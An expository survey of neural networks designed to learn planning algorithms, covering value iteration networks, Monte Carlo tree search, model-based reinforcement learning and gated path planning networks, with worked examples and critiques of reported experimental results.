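# Neural networks that learn planning algorithms: value iteration networks, the Predictron and MCTSnets

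## Planning algorithms and the idea of building them into a network

A planning algorithm chooses an action by working out where possible future actions would lead. Chess programs and route finders have long used planning algorithms whose steps programmers wrote by hand. A neural network instead produces its behaviour by passing numbers through layers of simple arithmetic, with weights set by training. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers combined the two by building networks whose layers carry out the steps of a planning algorithm, with the details learned in training. The main designs are the value iteration network, from the University of California, Berkeley, and the Predictron and MCTSnet, both from the London company DeepMind. Later researchers trained networks without this structure on tasks that seem to call for planning, then examined their internals for anything like planning.

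A network may be designed so that it can plan, and it may score well on its task after training, but neither fact shows that it uses planning to get that score.

### A maze the network has never seen

In *Value Iteration Networks*, Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) trained a conventional image-processing network to get from a starting cell to a goal on grids with randomly scattered obstacles. The network saw the whole map and had to avoid hitting anything. It learned from demonstrations of optimal moves in many grids and was then tested on new ones. It reached the goal in 97.9% of cases on 8×8 grids, 87.6% on 16×16 grids and 74.2% on 28×28 grids.

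This kind of network has a reactive policy, which maps what it observes to an action with no built-in planning computation. The extreme case is a table of memorized responses, one for each map. The network in the experiment was clearly better than that, since such a table would have no entry for almost every new map. But the network performed progressively worse as the grids grew. Tamar and colleagues acknowledge that a reactive policy could in principle learn the right response to every map, given enough examples. A 28×28 grid would require a very large number of them, because there are about 10²³⁶ ways to place the obstacles.

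By contrast, a person can solve a maze on a grid with a simple pencil-and-paper procedure. They write 0 on the goal, 1 on each free cell next to it, 2 on the unnumbered free neighbours of those cells, and so on until the start has a number. They then walk from the start, always stepping to a lower number. This works the first time on any maze that has a solution, because nothing in the procedure depends on a particular maze. But someone has to specify which cells are free, which is trivial on a drawn grid and much harder in a photograph of rough ground. This is the appeal of a hybrid network, which has the form of the procedure and learns the rest from data.

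### Values, and how to compute them

The standard formal setting for planning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states s, actions a, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the next state s′, and rewards R(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. In a maze, the states are the cells and the actions are the four moves. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

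A good policy collects high rewards over the long run. Rewards that arrive at different times are combined in a discounted sum, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. Discounting favours short routes. In an example from Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. The value function V(s) of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onwards, and the optimal value function gives the highest such sum that any policy could achieve.

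Value iteration computes the optimal values. It starts from any guess, commonly zero everywhere, and sweeps over all the states again and again with the update

Vₙ₊₁(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₙ(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states. In words: for each action, add the immediate reward to the discounted value of wherever the action is likely to lead, and keep the best total. The bracketed quantity is the action's Q-value. As the sweeps go on, the values converge to the optimal ones, and an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value then behaves optimally.

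A corridor of three cells, A, B and C, with the goal just beyond C, shows how it works. Stepping onto the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. Any other move gives 0, and γ = 0.9.

| Sweep | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Further sweeps change nothing. The pencil procedure is much the same, but uses distances instead of discounted rewards. The goal's influence spreads one cell per sweep, so the value of a start cell 40 steps away takes 40 sweeps to reflect the goal. Each update uses only the neighbouring cells, so a common type of network layer can perform it.

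Value iteration requires known transitions and rewards, and few enough states to sweep over. The number of states usually grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a situation, so the second condition soon fails as variables are added. *Bootstrapping Monte Carlo Tree Search with an Imperfect Heuristic* (2012) identifies this growth as a key reason why value iteration is little used on real planning tasks.

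### Sokoban

The puzzle game Sokoban shows how fast this happens. A warehouse keeper moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls, boxes and marked target squares. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead if the square beyond it has no wall or box. The keeper can't pull boxes. The level is solved when every box is on a target.

An empty 8×8 room has 64 states if only the player moves. With four boxes, it has about 38 million, and with five, roughly 450 million.

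Sokoban is difficult partly because of its size and partly because a wrong push can be permanent, whereas a player who takes a wrong step in an ordinary maze can walk back. A box in a corner is stuck because the keeper would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. A box against an outer wall can only slide along it, so the level is lost if that wall has no target left for the box. Players often notice such a mistake only many moves later, when the last box cannot reach its target. The order of the boxes also matters, since one box can block the way for another. A player who judges moves only by their immediate effect will therefore lose many levels, which is why researchers use the game to test planning.

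### Monte Carlo tree search

If sweeping over every state is hopeless, a planner can restrict itself to states that it might actually reach from the present one, and among those to the promising ones. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) does this by growing a tree. The root is the current state, the branches are actions and the nodes are the states they lead to. Guez, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Search with MCTSnets*, set out a version in which the tree stores, for each action a in each state s, a visit count N(s, a) and an average result Q(s, a). The algorithm runs many simulations, and each simulation goes through four stages:

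1. Select. Starting at the root, follow the branches that look best according to the stored statistics. A common rule takes the action with the largest Q(s, a) + c·√(log N(s) / N(s, a)), where N(s) counts visits to the state and c is a constant. The second term is large for actions that the search has seldom tried, so neglected branches get their turn.
2. Expand. On reaching a state that no earlier simulation has visited, add it to the tree as a new leaf.
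3. Evaluate. Estimate how good the leaf is, either by playing on from it with random or simple moves or by asking a network trained to predict values.
4. Back up. Carry the estimate back along the path to the root, adding the discounted rewards met on the way, and update every count and average.

The back-up step averages the returns of the simulations that tried an action. If an action has an average of 0.5 after three visits and the fourth simulation returns 0.9, the new average is 0.5 + (0.9 − 0.5)/4 = 0.6. When time runs out, the planner plays the root action with the most visits. It can stop after any number of simulations, and the statistics generally become more accurate the longer it runs. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program of 2016, combined this kind of search with trained networks.

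Programmers choose most of the rules in Monte Carlo tree search by hand, including the formula for selecting actions, the averaging of simulation results and the use of visit counts to choose the final action. An MCTSnet replaces these rules with learned components.

### Where the model comes from

Value iteration and MCTS both need a model, which predicts the next state and the reward. In a board game, the rules provide the model. There is no ready-made model for a robot arm, so the agent must either learn one or do without.

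Reinforcement learning, which is learning from trial, error and reward, includes model-free and model-based methods. Model-free methods train a policy or a value function directly from experience. Model-based methods learn to predict the environment and then plan with the predictions. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of neural versions of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), divides planning into decision-time planning, where the agent thinks ahead before it acts, and background planning, where it uses imagined experience to improve its policy between actions. Only decision-time planning fits the narrower sense of choosing an action by working out consequences at the moment of decision.

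"Model-free" describes how a network is trained, and a network trained this way can still plan. Tamar and colleagues point out that their network looks like any other policy from the outside, so model-free methods can train it even though it contains a planning computation. A reactive policy, which doesn't look ahead when it acts, can also appear to have considerable foresight, because training has favoured actions with good long-term consequences.

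When a model is learned first and used for planning afterwards, it is trained to predict accurately rather than to help the planner make good decisions. A model of a maze could spend most of its capacity on the texture of the walls and get one doorway wrong, yet still be excellent by most measures of prediction. *The Predictron* (Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2017) observes that earlier systems could predict future video frames almost to the pixel but had not overtaken the best model-free methods on hard tasks with raw visual input. Planning can also make the effect of model errors worse, because a planner picks the action with the best predicted outcome and so tends to favour actions whose outcomes the model overestimates. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) warns that an agent may seek out the few states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong.

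Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how a model's prediction accuracy relates to planning performance on cart-pole, a standard task in which a controller moves a cart to keep a pole upright on it. They trained 1,000 models and compared each one's prediction score with the reward a planner earned by using it. Better prediction tended to go with higher reward on data from expert runs, but they found no clear trend on data covering the whole range of states. They also took one good model and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would hurt the planner without hurting prediction. The planner's reward fell from 176 to 98 while the prediction score slightly improved. Because they searched for a bad model, this shows that such models exist but not how often ordinary training produces them, so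 the comparison across 1,000 models is more worrying.

### Training through the planner

One remedy is to train the model and the planner together, end to end, on the quality of the final decision. This limits which planners can be used.

Networks learn by gradient descent. Training measures the error of the output, calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter that error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The calculation works backwards from the output through each step of the computation, multiplying derivatives. If a planner comes between the learned model and the output, the derivatives have to pass through it, so the planner must be differentiable.

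Value iteration passes this test. It consists of additions, multiplications and maxima, and the derivative passes through each maximum to the action with the highest value (ties aside). Suppose the network has to learn the goal reward r in the corridor above. After three sweeps V(A) = 0.81r, so raising r by 0.1 raises V(A) by 0.081. The training procedure can therefore use an error at A to work out how to correct a reward three moves away.

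MCTS is harder to differentiate because its selection stage makes discrete choices, such as whether to take the left or right branch. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves such a choice unchanged and occasionally flips it, so there is no useful derivative to pass back. Guez and colleagues could differentiate most of their network but needed a different method for the choice of branches.

The planning networks also use two standard building blocks, convolution and recurrence. A convolutional layer slides one small grid of weights, often 3×3, across an image and computes each output from the patch beneath it. Because the same weights apply everywhere, a pattern learned in one part of the image can be detected in any other. Recurrence means feeding a layer's output back into the same layer repeatedly, so the network can carry out many steps with few weights.

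A feed-forward network, which has no loops, can carry out a fixed number of iterations of an algorithm if it is deep enough to give each iteration its own layer. Pang and Werbos, in *Neural Network Design for J Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming* (1998), held that the standard feed-forward network of their day cannot represent iterative algorithms at all, which seems too strong, at least when the number of iterations is fixed. Tamar and colleagues note that their own design could be built with separate layers, but that this version has many more weights to learn and so needs much more data. The argument for recurrence is therefore about inductive bias, meaning what a network's structure makes easy or hard for it to learn.

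### Forerunners

Several of these ideas were in print by 1990. Schmidhuber (1990), in *An on-line algorithm for dynamic reinforcement learning and planning in reactive environments*, trained a recurrent network as a differentiable model of the environment and explored using it to plan sequences of actions. Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* explains how such a model trains a controller network. The model predicts the controller's next inputs, including special "pain" and "pleasure" signals, and gradients flow back through the model into the controller's weights. In a pole-balancing test, the best results came from replacing the learned model with the exact equations of the system. Thrun, Möller and Linden (1990), in *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, came closer to planning at decision time. One network proposed a plan, and gradient descent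 through a chain of learned models then improved it.

Sutton described Dyna in the same year, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*. Dyna, a form of background planning, mixes real steps with imagined ones from a learned model and learns from both in the same way. In a maze of 6 by 9 cells, with 100 imagined steps for each real one, it generally found the best path by its fourth trip from start to goal. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that Dyna and Schmidhuber's system share the same outer loop, learning a model from real data and using it to improve the policy, but that Dyna's model is a table and Schmidhuber's is a differentiable network.

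Dyna learned the particular maze it was in, whereas Pang and Werbos wanted a network that could take in a picture of any maze and output its value function without retraining. They built one from a small recurrent unit, repeated at every cell with the same weights. Ilin, Kozma and Werbos (2007), in *Beyond Feedforward Models Trained by Backpropagation*, trained a network of this family on 30 mazes of 5 by 5 cells and tested it on 10 new ones. With a faster training method, 75 to 80% of the directions implied by its values were correct, while the older method stayed near 50%, which they describe as chance. Even at 80%, a five-step walk would be free of errors only a third of the time if errors fell independently. A conventional planning algorithm had already computed the correct values used as training targets. Weights shared across the grid and a loop that refines the values are also central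 to the value iteration network, published nine years later.

### Looking inside a trained network

A network built to run value iteration may have learned to use its layers for something else, and planning may also have emerged in a network with no structure for it. To find out what a network has learned, researchers need methods that work on its activations, the numbers passed between layers as it runs.

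A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from those activations. To test whether a Sokoban network's activations already encode the direction in which a certain box will move, a researcher records them in thousands of positions, labels each position with the direction the box later moved, and checks how well a weighted sum of the activations predicts the label in new positions. The probe is limited to a weighted sum because a more powerful classifier could compute the direction itself.

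A successful probe shows that the information is present in a network's activations, but not that the network uses it. For example, a network that moves through a maze by following the left-hand wall may still have activations that contain much of the map it was shown. A probe might recover a fair estimate of the distance to the goal from them, even though the network doesn't use that distance to choose its moves.

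A causal intervention tests whether the network uses the information that a probe detects. The researcher changes the activations while the network is running, for instance by shifting them towards the pattern that the probe classifies as "this box goes left", and observes what the network does next. If the box then goes left, and random changes of the same size have no such effect, this is good evidence that the network uses that information. It is not conclusive, because a large enough change can push the activations into a state that would never occur naturally, where the network's behaviour may reveal little about how it normally works.

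## Value iteration networks

In a maze, value iteration applies the same rule to every cell, updating its value from those of its neighbours, much as a convolutional layer processes an image. The value iteration network (VIN) uses this similarity. Tamar and colleagues won a best paper award for it at NIPS 2016, a leading machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS.

A VIN plans by building and solving a simplified MDP. In the maze task, the full state includes the arrangement of the obstacles as well as the agent's position, so a 28×28 grid has an enormous number of possible states. The VIN's MDP covers only the map it has just received, so it has one state for each of the 784 cells. Training adjusts the rewards and transitions of this MDP so that its solution is useful for choosing real moves. Tamar and colleagues do not require them to match the real rewards and transitions.

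### From a map to a move

In the grid experiments, the input is a pair of images the size of the grid, one with a 1 at every obstacle and the other with a 1 at the goal, together with the agent's position. The network turns this into a move in six steps:

1. Reward map. A small convolutional network converts the two images into a map R̄ with one number per cell, which serves as the reward for being there.
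2. Q-values. A convolutional layer computes one output image, or channel, for each action a of the planning MDP. Each channel has two 3×3 grids of weights, or kernels, one for the reward map and one for the current values V̄, which start at zero. For the cell in row i and column j, Q̄ₐ(i, j) = Σ [ Wᴿₐ(k, l) · R̄(i + k, j + l) + Wⱽₐ(k, l) · V̄(i + k, j + l) ], where k and l each run over −1, 0 and 1.
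3. Values. In each cell, the network keeps the highest Q-value: V̄(i, j) = max over a of Q̄ₐ(i, j).
4. Repetition. The network stacks the new V̄ on the reward map and passes both through the same layer again, for K iterations in all.
5. Attention. The network picks out the final Q-values at the agent's own cell and discards the rest.
6. Move. One last layer forms a weighted sum of these Q-values for each real move and converts the sums into probabilities: π(a | s) ∝ exp( Σ U(a, c) · Q̄(s, c) ), where the sum runs over the channels c.

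The value kernels Wⱽ act as discounted transition probabilities. Suppose the kernels for "right" have a 1 in the centre of Wᴿ, 0.9 in the right-hand position of Wⱽ, and zeros elsewhere. The formula in step 2 then gives the cell's own reward plus 0.9 times the value of the cell to the right, which is what value iteration computes for a move that always succeeds. For an agent that slips diagonally a fifth of the time, Wⱽ could instead have 0.72 on the right-hand neighbour and 0.09 on each of the cells above and below it.

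Tamar and colleagues wrote their formula as a sum over the reward map alone and explained in the text that the values are included later. One reviewer objected that this was not value iteration. The version above, with separate weights for rewards and values, follows *Gated Path Planning Networks* (Lee, Parisotto and colleagues, 2018).

In a maze, the attention step discards nothing the agent needs, since the agent can choose a move using only the Q-values of its own cell. It also greatly reduces the number of weights the last layer must learn, compared with taking the whole map as input.

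### What the designer chooses and what training finds

The grid-world network is small, with about 4,300 weights (leaving out the constant terms that some layers add).

| Part | Designer's choice | Learned in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward map | Two layers, with 150 channels between them | About 4,050 weights |
| Planning step | Ten channels, 3×3 kernels, the same kernels in every cell, then a maximum | 180 weights |
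| Repetition | The number of iterations, K | Nothing |
| Attention | Take the Q-values at the agent's cell | Nothing |
| Move | One layer, from ten Q-values to eight moves | 80 weights |

There are ten channels but only eight moves, so a channel in a trained VIN need not stand for any particular move.

Tamar and colleagues write that VINs "learn to plan". In the reviews that NIPS (2016) published with the paper, one reviewer objected to this phrase because the planning process is fixed and the network learns only the parameters of a model for which that process gives useful results. The objection seems right, since training could not, for example, turn the repeated sums and maxima into a tree search. Another reviewer pointed out that the designer has to know a lot in advance, including a suitable state space, the form of the rewards and transitions, and the planning horizon. The reviewer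 thought this knowledge would probably be enough to build an approximate model for a conventional planner.

### Five cells in a row

For example, suppose an agent can move left or right along a row of five cells. The rightmost cell has a reward of 1, the others have 0, and the discount is 0.9. For each cell, the "left" channel adds the cell's own reward to 0.9 times the value of the cell to its left, and the "right" channel does the same with the cell to its right. All values start at zero. The task ends at the rightmost cell, so its value stays at 1 after the first iteration.

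| Iteration | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 (goal) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the second iteration, for example, cell 4 has a "left" Q-value of 0 and a "right" Q-value of 0.9 × 1, so its value becomes the maximum, 0.9. The leftmost cell stays at zero until the fifth iteration. If the goal were at the other end of a longer row, that cell's values would also be zero for the first four iterations, so a policy could not use them to choose a direction.

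A real VIN's values would first differ from this table at the goal. In ordinary value iteration, the programmer marks the goal as an absorbing state, where the agent stays and receives no further reward. Nardelli, Synnaeve and colleagues (2018), in *Value Propagation Networks*, stress that tasks with an end need this. But a VIN applies the same kernels to every cell, including the goal, so from the third iteration the goal's value also includes 0.9 times the value of cell 4. It rises to 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81, as though the agent could leave the goal and return to collect the reward again. After five iterations the row is 0.66, 0.73, 1.47, 1.63, 2.47. The leftmost cell still stays at zero until the fifth iteration, and the values still increase towards the goal, so the best move from every other cell is the same. These values are correct for a planning MDP that gives the reward on every visit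 to the goal, which is a different task from the real one.

Tamar and colleagues give the general rule that a goal L steps away needs at least L iterations. The leftmost cell is four steps from the goal, and four iterations are enough to choose a move there. In the code of *Value Iteration Networks in PyTorch*, a later reimplementation, the network computes the Q-values once more after the last value update. In their experiments, Tamar and colleagues set K to 10 on 8×8 grids, 20 on 16×16 grids and 36 on 28×28 grids. *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers* (2024) describes a much deeper successor for 100×100 mazes.

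### Walls that the agent can walk through

On a real grid, stepping right causes a collision if an obstacle is in the way. The kernels of the grid-world VIN cannot represent this effect of obstacles, because the weights for "right" are the same in every cell. The agent can therefore walk through walls in the planning MDP, and the reward map has to penalize this enough that the best path goes around them.

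How well this works depends on the length of the detour. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 for a free cell and 1 for an obstacle, with no discounting. Walking through the obstacle then adds about the same penalty as 100 extra steps, so the planner goes around if the detour is shorter than that and through the wall if it is longer. Paths on an 8×8 grid are too short for the planner to choose the wall, but detours in a large maze can be long enough. Training only on small maps does not push a network to learn a higher penalty for obstacles, and Nardelli and colleagues found this to be one of the main difficulties in moving to larger maps. Some later designs avoid the problem by letting the transitions differ from cell to cell.

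### Results on random grids

Tamar and colleagues generated 5,000 random grids of each size, with seven shortest paths per grid, and trained the network to predict the expert's next move. They compared it with two reactive networks. The first, whose failures on larger grids were described at the start, was a conventional image-processing network with five convolutional layers. The second was a fully convolutional network, a type common in image labelling. Its first layer had kernels large enough to span the whole map, which gave every cell direct access to the goal's position. On a 28×28 grid, that layer alone had more than 900,000 weights.

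"Value Iteration Networks" reports how often each network's move differed from the expert's, and how often the network reached the goal on a new map without hitting anything.

| Grid | VIN: wrong moves | VIN: success | Conventional: wrong moves | Conventional: success | Fully convolutional: wrong moves | Fully convolutional: success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8×8 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 2% | 97.9% | 1% | 97.3% |
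| 16×16 | 5% | 99.3% | 10% | 87.6% | 7% | 88.3% |
| 28×28 | 11% | 97% | 13% | 74.2% | 9% | 76.6% |

On the largest grids, the fully convolutional network disagreed with the expert less often than the VIN did, but it failed almost eight times as often. This is possible because many disagreements are harmless. Open ground usually has several shortest paths, and a network that takes a different one from the expert is marked wrong but still reaches the goal. A wrong move next to an obstacle, however, can end the journey. If every wrong move ended the journey and errors occurred at random, a network with an 11% error rate would complete only about 31% of ten-move journeys. The VIN completed 97% of its journeys, so nearly all its wrong moves must have been harmless. Its successful paths were also barely longer than the shortest ones, on average.

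Tamar and colleagues conclude that the VIN's structure concentrates its errors on unimportant parts of the path, while reactive networks learn the easily predictable moves and still fail the task. The training data may be another reason, though they did not test this. All the networks trained on positions along shortest paths. A VIN that strays from such a path still has Q-values for the cell it reaches and can follow them to the goal, whereas a reactive network may be in a position unlike anything in its training data. Either way, success rate is a better measure of a planner than agreement with an expert, and studies that report only agreement could miss most of the difference between the networks.

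"Value Iteration Networks" also tests a hierarchical VIN, which first plans on a copy of the map at half the resolution. It then enlarges the coarse values to full size and feeds them into the ordinary planning module as an extra reward layer. Each iteration on the coarse map spreads information about a distant goal twice as far. On 28×28 grids, with the number of iterations, K, cut from 36 to 16, the success rate rose from 97% to 98.1% and the share of wrong moves fell from 11% to 5%.

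### Depth or shared weights

With 36 iterations, the VIN is much deeper than either reactive network, so its advantage might come from depth alone. On 16×16 grids, Tamar and colleagues tested a version with separate weights for each iteration, which has roughly 3,600 weights in its planning module, compared with 180 in the original.

| Share of the training data | Success with shared weights | Success with separate weights |
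| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 98.2% | 91.9% |
| 50% | 99.4% | 95.2% |
| 100% | 99.3% | 95.6% |

Sharing the weights helped at every amount of data, and most when data were scarce, as expected if sharing helps by providing a good inductive bias. However, the version with separate weights still reached 91.9% with a fifth of the data, compared with 87.6% and 88.3% for the reactive networks with all of it. Much of the VIN's advantage must therefore come from features that both versions have, including the depth, the local kernels, the repeated access to the reward map and the attention step. The experiment does not separate the effects of these features.

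### Learning by trial and error

The networks described so far learned from an expert, but Tamar and colleagues also trained VINs by reinforcement learning. The agent could move in four directions and received +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into a hole and −0.01 for any other step. An untrained agent almost never finds a distant goal by chance, so they began training with goals one step away and increased the distance whenever the agent's average return passed a threshold.

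On new 8×8 maps, the VIN reached the goal 90.9% of the time and a conventional convolutional network 86.9%. On 16×16 maps, the VIN succeeded 82.5% of the time and the conventional network 33.1%, even though the conventional network had twice as many training iterations. The training schedule may partly explain the larger gap. A network that learns slowly stays on easy maps for longer and gets less practice on hard ones, so an early disadvantage can grow. The VIN also did clearly worse here than when it had an expert to imitate, and later researchers found its training unstable.

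### Mars, a moving particle and Wikipedia

In the grid experiments, the input marked the obstacles. Tamar and colleagues set the reward map a harder test with overhead photographs of Mars. They divided the terrain into patches of 128×128 pixels, laid a 16×16 grid over each, and counted a cell as an obstacle if it contained a slope of 10 degrees or more. The network was trained on shortest paths from 10,000 patches. It received only the greyscale photograph and the goal, not the elevation data, so it had to learn from the paths which kinds of ground to avoid.

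The VIN succeeded on 84.8% of new patches. For comparison, Tamar and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise obstacles in the same photographs, using the correct labels, and gave its output to an exact planner. This combination succeeded on 90.3%. They describe that as the best achievable result, though it is only the best with that classifier. Because the planner was exact, all the combination's failures came from misjudged terrain. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners (2021)* describes the same weakness in VINs as an "algorithmic bottleneck". If a network has had too little data to predict the rewards well, the plans that value iteration derives from them will be equally poor. The Mars result shows that a VIN can learn a usable reward map from raw images without labels. It provides little evidence about whether the planning structure was necessary, since Tamar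 and colleagues report no reactive network on this task.

The next task had no natural grid. A particle with mass and inertia had to reach a goal among obstacles that pushed it back on contact, and the policy controlled the horizontal and vertical forces on it. The VIN planned on a coarse 16×16 map. Its attention step then selected a 5×5 patch of values around the particle, and a three-layer network converted those values into forces. After training on 200 layouts, the VIN brought the particle to an average distance of 0.30 from the goal on those layouts and 0.35 on 40 new ones. The distances for a reactive network were 0.39 and 0.59, so the VIN's performance dropped much less on new layouts. The VIN had an advantage, though, because Tamar and colleagues initialised its transition kernels with the correct discounted grid moves to compensate for the small number of layouts. Training then had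 to find the rewards and adjust the rest.

In the last task, the agent was given four sentences from a page on Wikipedia for Schools, a site with over 6,000 pages, and had to find the page by following links. The planning MDP was a graph of the top two levels of categories, less than 3% of the site, with its transitions fixed by the links. The reward for each category depended on how similar it was to the four sentences. The VIN added the planning module's output to that of an existing reactive policy. A run counted as a success if the correct link was among the network's top four choices at every step.

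Starting from the main page, the VIN succeeded on 1,030 of 2,000 queries and the reactive policy alone on 1,025. From random pages, the VIN succeeded on 346 of 4,000 and the reactive policy on 304. Tamar and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the site. From the main page, a reader can choose the category closest to the query at each step, while from a random page the reader may first have to return to the main page, which takes planning. The explanation is plausible, but 42 extra successes in 4,000 is weak evidence. If the two policies were equally good and their successes independent, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in twelve.

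A preliminary test on the full Wikipedia, with 4.8 million pages, also gave mixed results. The VIN used the whole schools edition as a simplified map for planning. Its first choice of link was wrong slightly less often than the reactive policy's (50.6% against 52.0%), and its average reward was higher (0.304 against 0.278). But the correct link was missing from its top four choices more often (26.1% against 24.4%).

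### Does the trained network carry out value iteration?

One conference reviewer was not convinced that the gains came from planning, since a VIN might just be a very deep convolutional network that happens to train well. The reviewer asked for more visualisation, and raised the paper's ratings after the authors responded.

The most direct evidence in the paper is a plot of the learned reward and value maps for one sample grid. The reward was strongly negative at obstacles, strongly positive at the goal and slightly negative everywhere else. This is almost the reward map that a programmer would have written, although the training data contained only the expert's moves and no target rewards. The values peaked at the goal and sloped up towards it around the obstacles. The value map is weaker evidence, because value iteration is not the only procedure that would produce such a slope. Others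 that spread a signal outwards from the goal and weaken it near obstacles would too.

In the grid-world version, the last layer receives only ten numbers, all from the agent's own cell, and each iteration carries information at most one cell further. If the network reliably steers the agent toward a distant goal, information about that goal must have travelled across the map step by step. This need not be true of the Wikipedia network, because its reactive part can choose links without help from the planner.

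However, the values that spread across the map need not be expected sums of rewards. The planning step is value iteration for some MDP if the value weights in each channel are all non-negative and add up to less than 1, because they are then transition probabilities multiplied by a discount. Training does not enforce this, so it could produce negative weights, which cannot be probabilities, or weights that add up to more than 1, which would make distant rewards count for more than near ones. The grid-world network has only 90 of these weights, but Tamar and colleagues did not report them. Lee and colleagues later inspected the weights and rewards of their own VINs to learn why the networks did so well on mazes where the agent has to turn before it can change direction, but they found no explanation in a preliminary analysis.

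Ishida and Henriques (2021), in *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners*, examined the Q-values instead. They trained a VIN on 4,000 mazes and found that in 24.6% of states, at least one move into a wall scored as high as or higher than a legal move. The agent also often got stuck at false peaks in the value map, away from the goal. These faults are evidence against accurate planning, but they don't rule out value iteration, which could produce the same faults if the reward map's penalties were too small at some walls.

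Another way to check whether a VIN has learned value iteration is to run it for more iterations on larger maps. Its kernels are the same in every cell and every iteration, so a VIN that had learned the algorithm on small maps should need only more iterations to handle larger ones, provided that its penalties for obstacles were high enough. Nardelli and colleagues expected this from the analogy with value iteration, but in their reinforcement learning experiments, VINs did not generalise to larger maps in this way.

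## Does the value iteration structure help?

The VIN failed to carry over to larger maps, and researchers responded by changing it in two opposite ways. Some loosened its structure until little of value iteration remained. Others kept the algorithm and corrected the points where the VIN departs from it. Both approaches improved the results.

### Replacing the maximum with a memory

Lee and colleagues noticed that a VIN is an unusual recurrent network. An ordinary recurrent network passes weighted sums of its input and its previous state through a nonlinear function. In a VIN, that function is a maximum over channels, and the state is a single number per cell. Simple recurrent networks are hard to train over many steps, and Lee and colleagues suspected that the VIN had the same problem.

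The Gated Path Planning Network (GPPN) replaces the VIN's update with a long short-term memory (LSTM), a standard recurrent unit published in 1997. An LSTM stores a memory, and at each step its learned gates determine how much of the old memory to keep, how much new information to add and how much to output. When a gate keeps nearly all of the memory, gradients also pass back through that step almost unchanged. In a GPPN, every cell of the map has such a memory, and a convolution feeds it the outputs of nearby cells. The GPPN doesn't take a maximum over actions, and none of its numbers has to represent a value. In the experiments, its iterations receive the reward map only at the start, whereas value iteration adds the reward in every sweep.

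Lee and colleagues compared the two networks, with roughly equal numbers of weights, on 15×15 mazes. Depending on the test, the agent could move in four directions, move in eight directions, or drive forward and turn. The table shows the share of starting positions from which each network found a shortest path in new mazes.

| Training mazes | Four directions: VIN | GPPN | Eight directions: VIN | GPPN | Drive and turn: VIN | GPPN |
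| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 90.3% | 97.8% | 88.1% | 97.6% | 97.5% | 98.0% |
| 25,000 | 93.9% | 99.2% | 96.3% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 99.3% |
| 100,000 | 97.3% | 99.9% | 97.1% | 99.7% | 98.9% | 99.9% |

A good inductive bias should help most when data are scarce, so Lee and colleagues expected the VIN to compare best when trained on only 10,000 mazes. They report instead that it fell further behind with less data. That is true when the agent moves in four or eight directions, but when it drives and turns, the gap is smallest at 10,000 mazes. The VIN was not ahead in any of these comparisons.

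The VIN was also much more sensitive than the GPPN to kernel size and the number of iterations. With 11×11 kernels, information moves five cells per iteration instead of one. This helped the GPPN, which needed only 5 iterations to find shortest paths from 93.0% of positions in the four-direction mazes, close to the best VIN's 93.9% with 20 iterations. Large kernels made the VIN worse. In the drive-and-turn mazes, the score of a VIN with 11×11 kernels fell from 87.9% with 5 iterations to 22.3% with 20, and with 30 its training diverged. The GPPN scored 99.2% with the same kernel size and 30 iterations.

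The VIN's results also varied more between training runs than the GPPN's. Over seven runs on the same four-direction mazes, the VIN averaged 85.8% with a standard deviation of 6.6 points, while the GPPN averaged 98.9% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

In a harder test, the networks had to infer a maze's map from first-person images from the video game Doom, taken at every position in the maze, and then plan on it. The GPPN found shortest paths from 94.1% of positions in new four-direction mazes, and the VIN from 79.0%. On the training mazes, both inferred the map with 99.9% accuracy, but the GPPN found shortest paths from 99.4% of positions and the VIN from only 82.3%, so much of the VIN's difficulty was in planning rather than in reading the images.

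### An algorithm that training fails to find

Lee and colleagues conclude that a good path planner does not need the VIN's inductive biases. This holds for the maximum and the single value per cell, but the GPPN keeps much of the VIN's structure, since it applies one local rule to every cell and repeats it many times. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about whether local, repeated computation helps. A later Sokoban agent, discussed below, uses layers similar to the GPPN's without any structure designed for planning.

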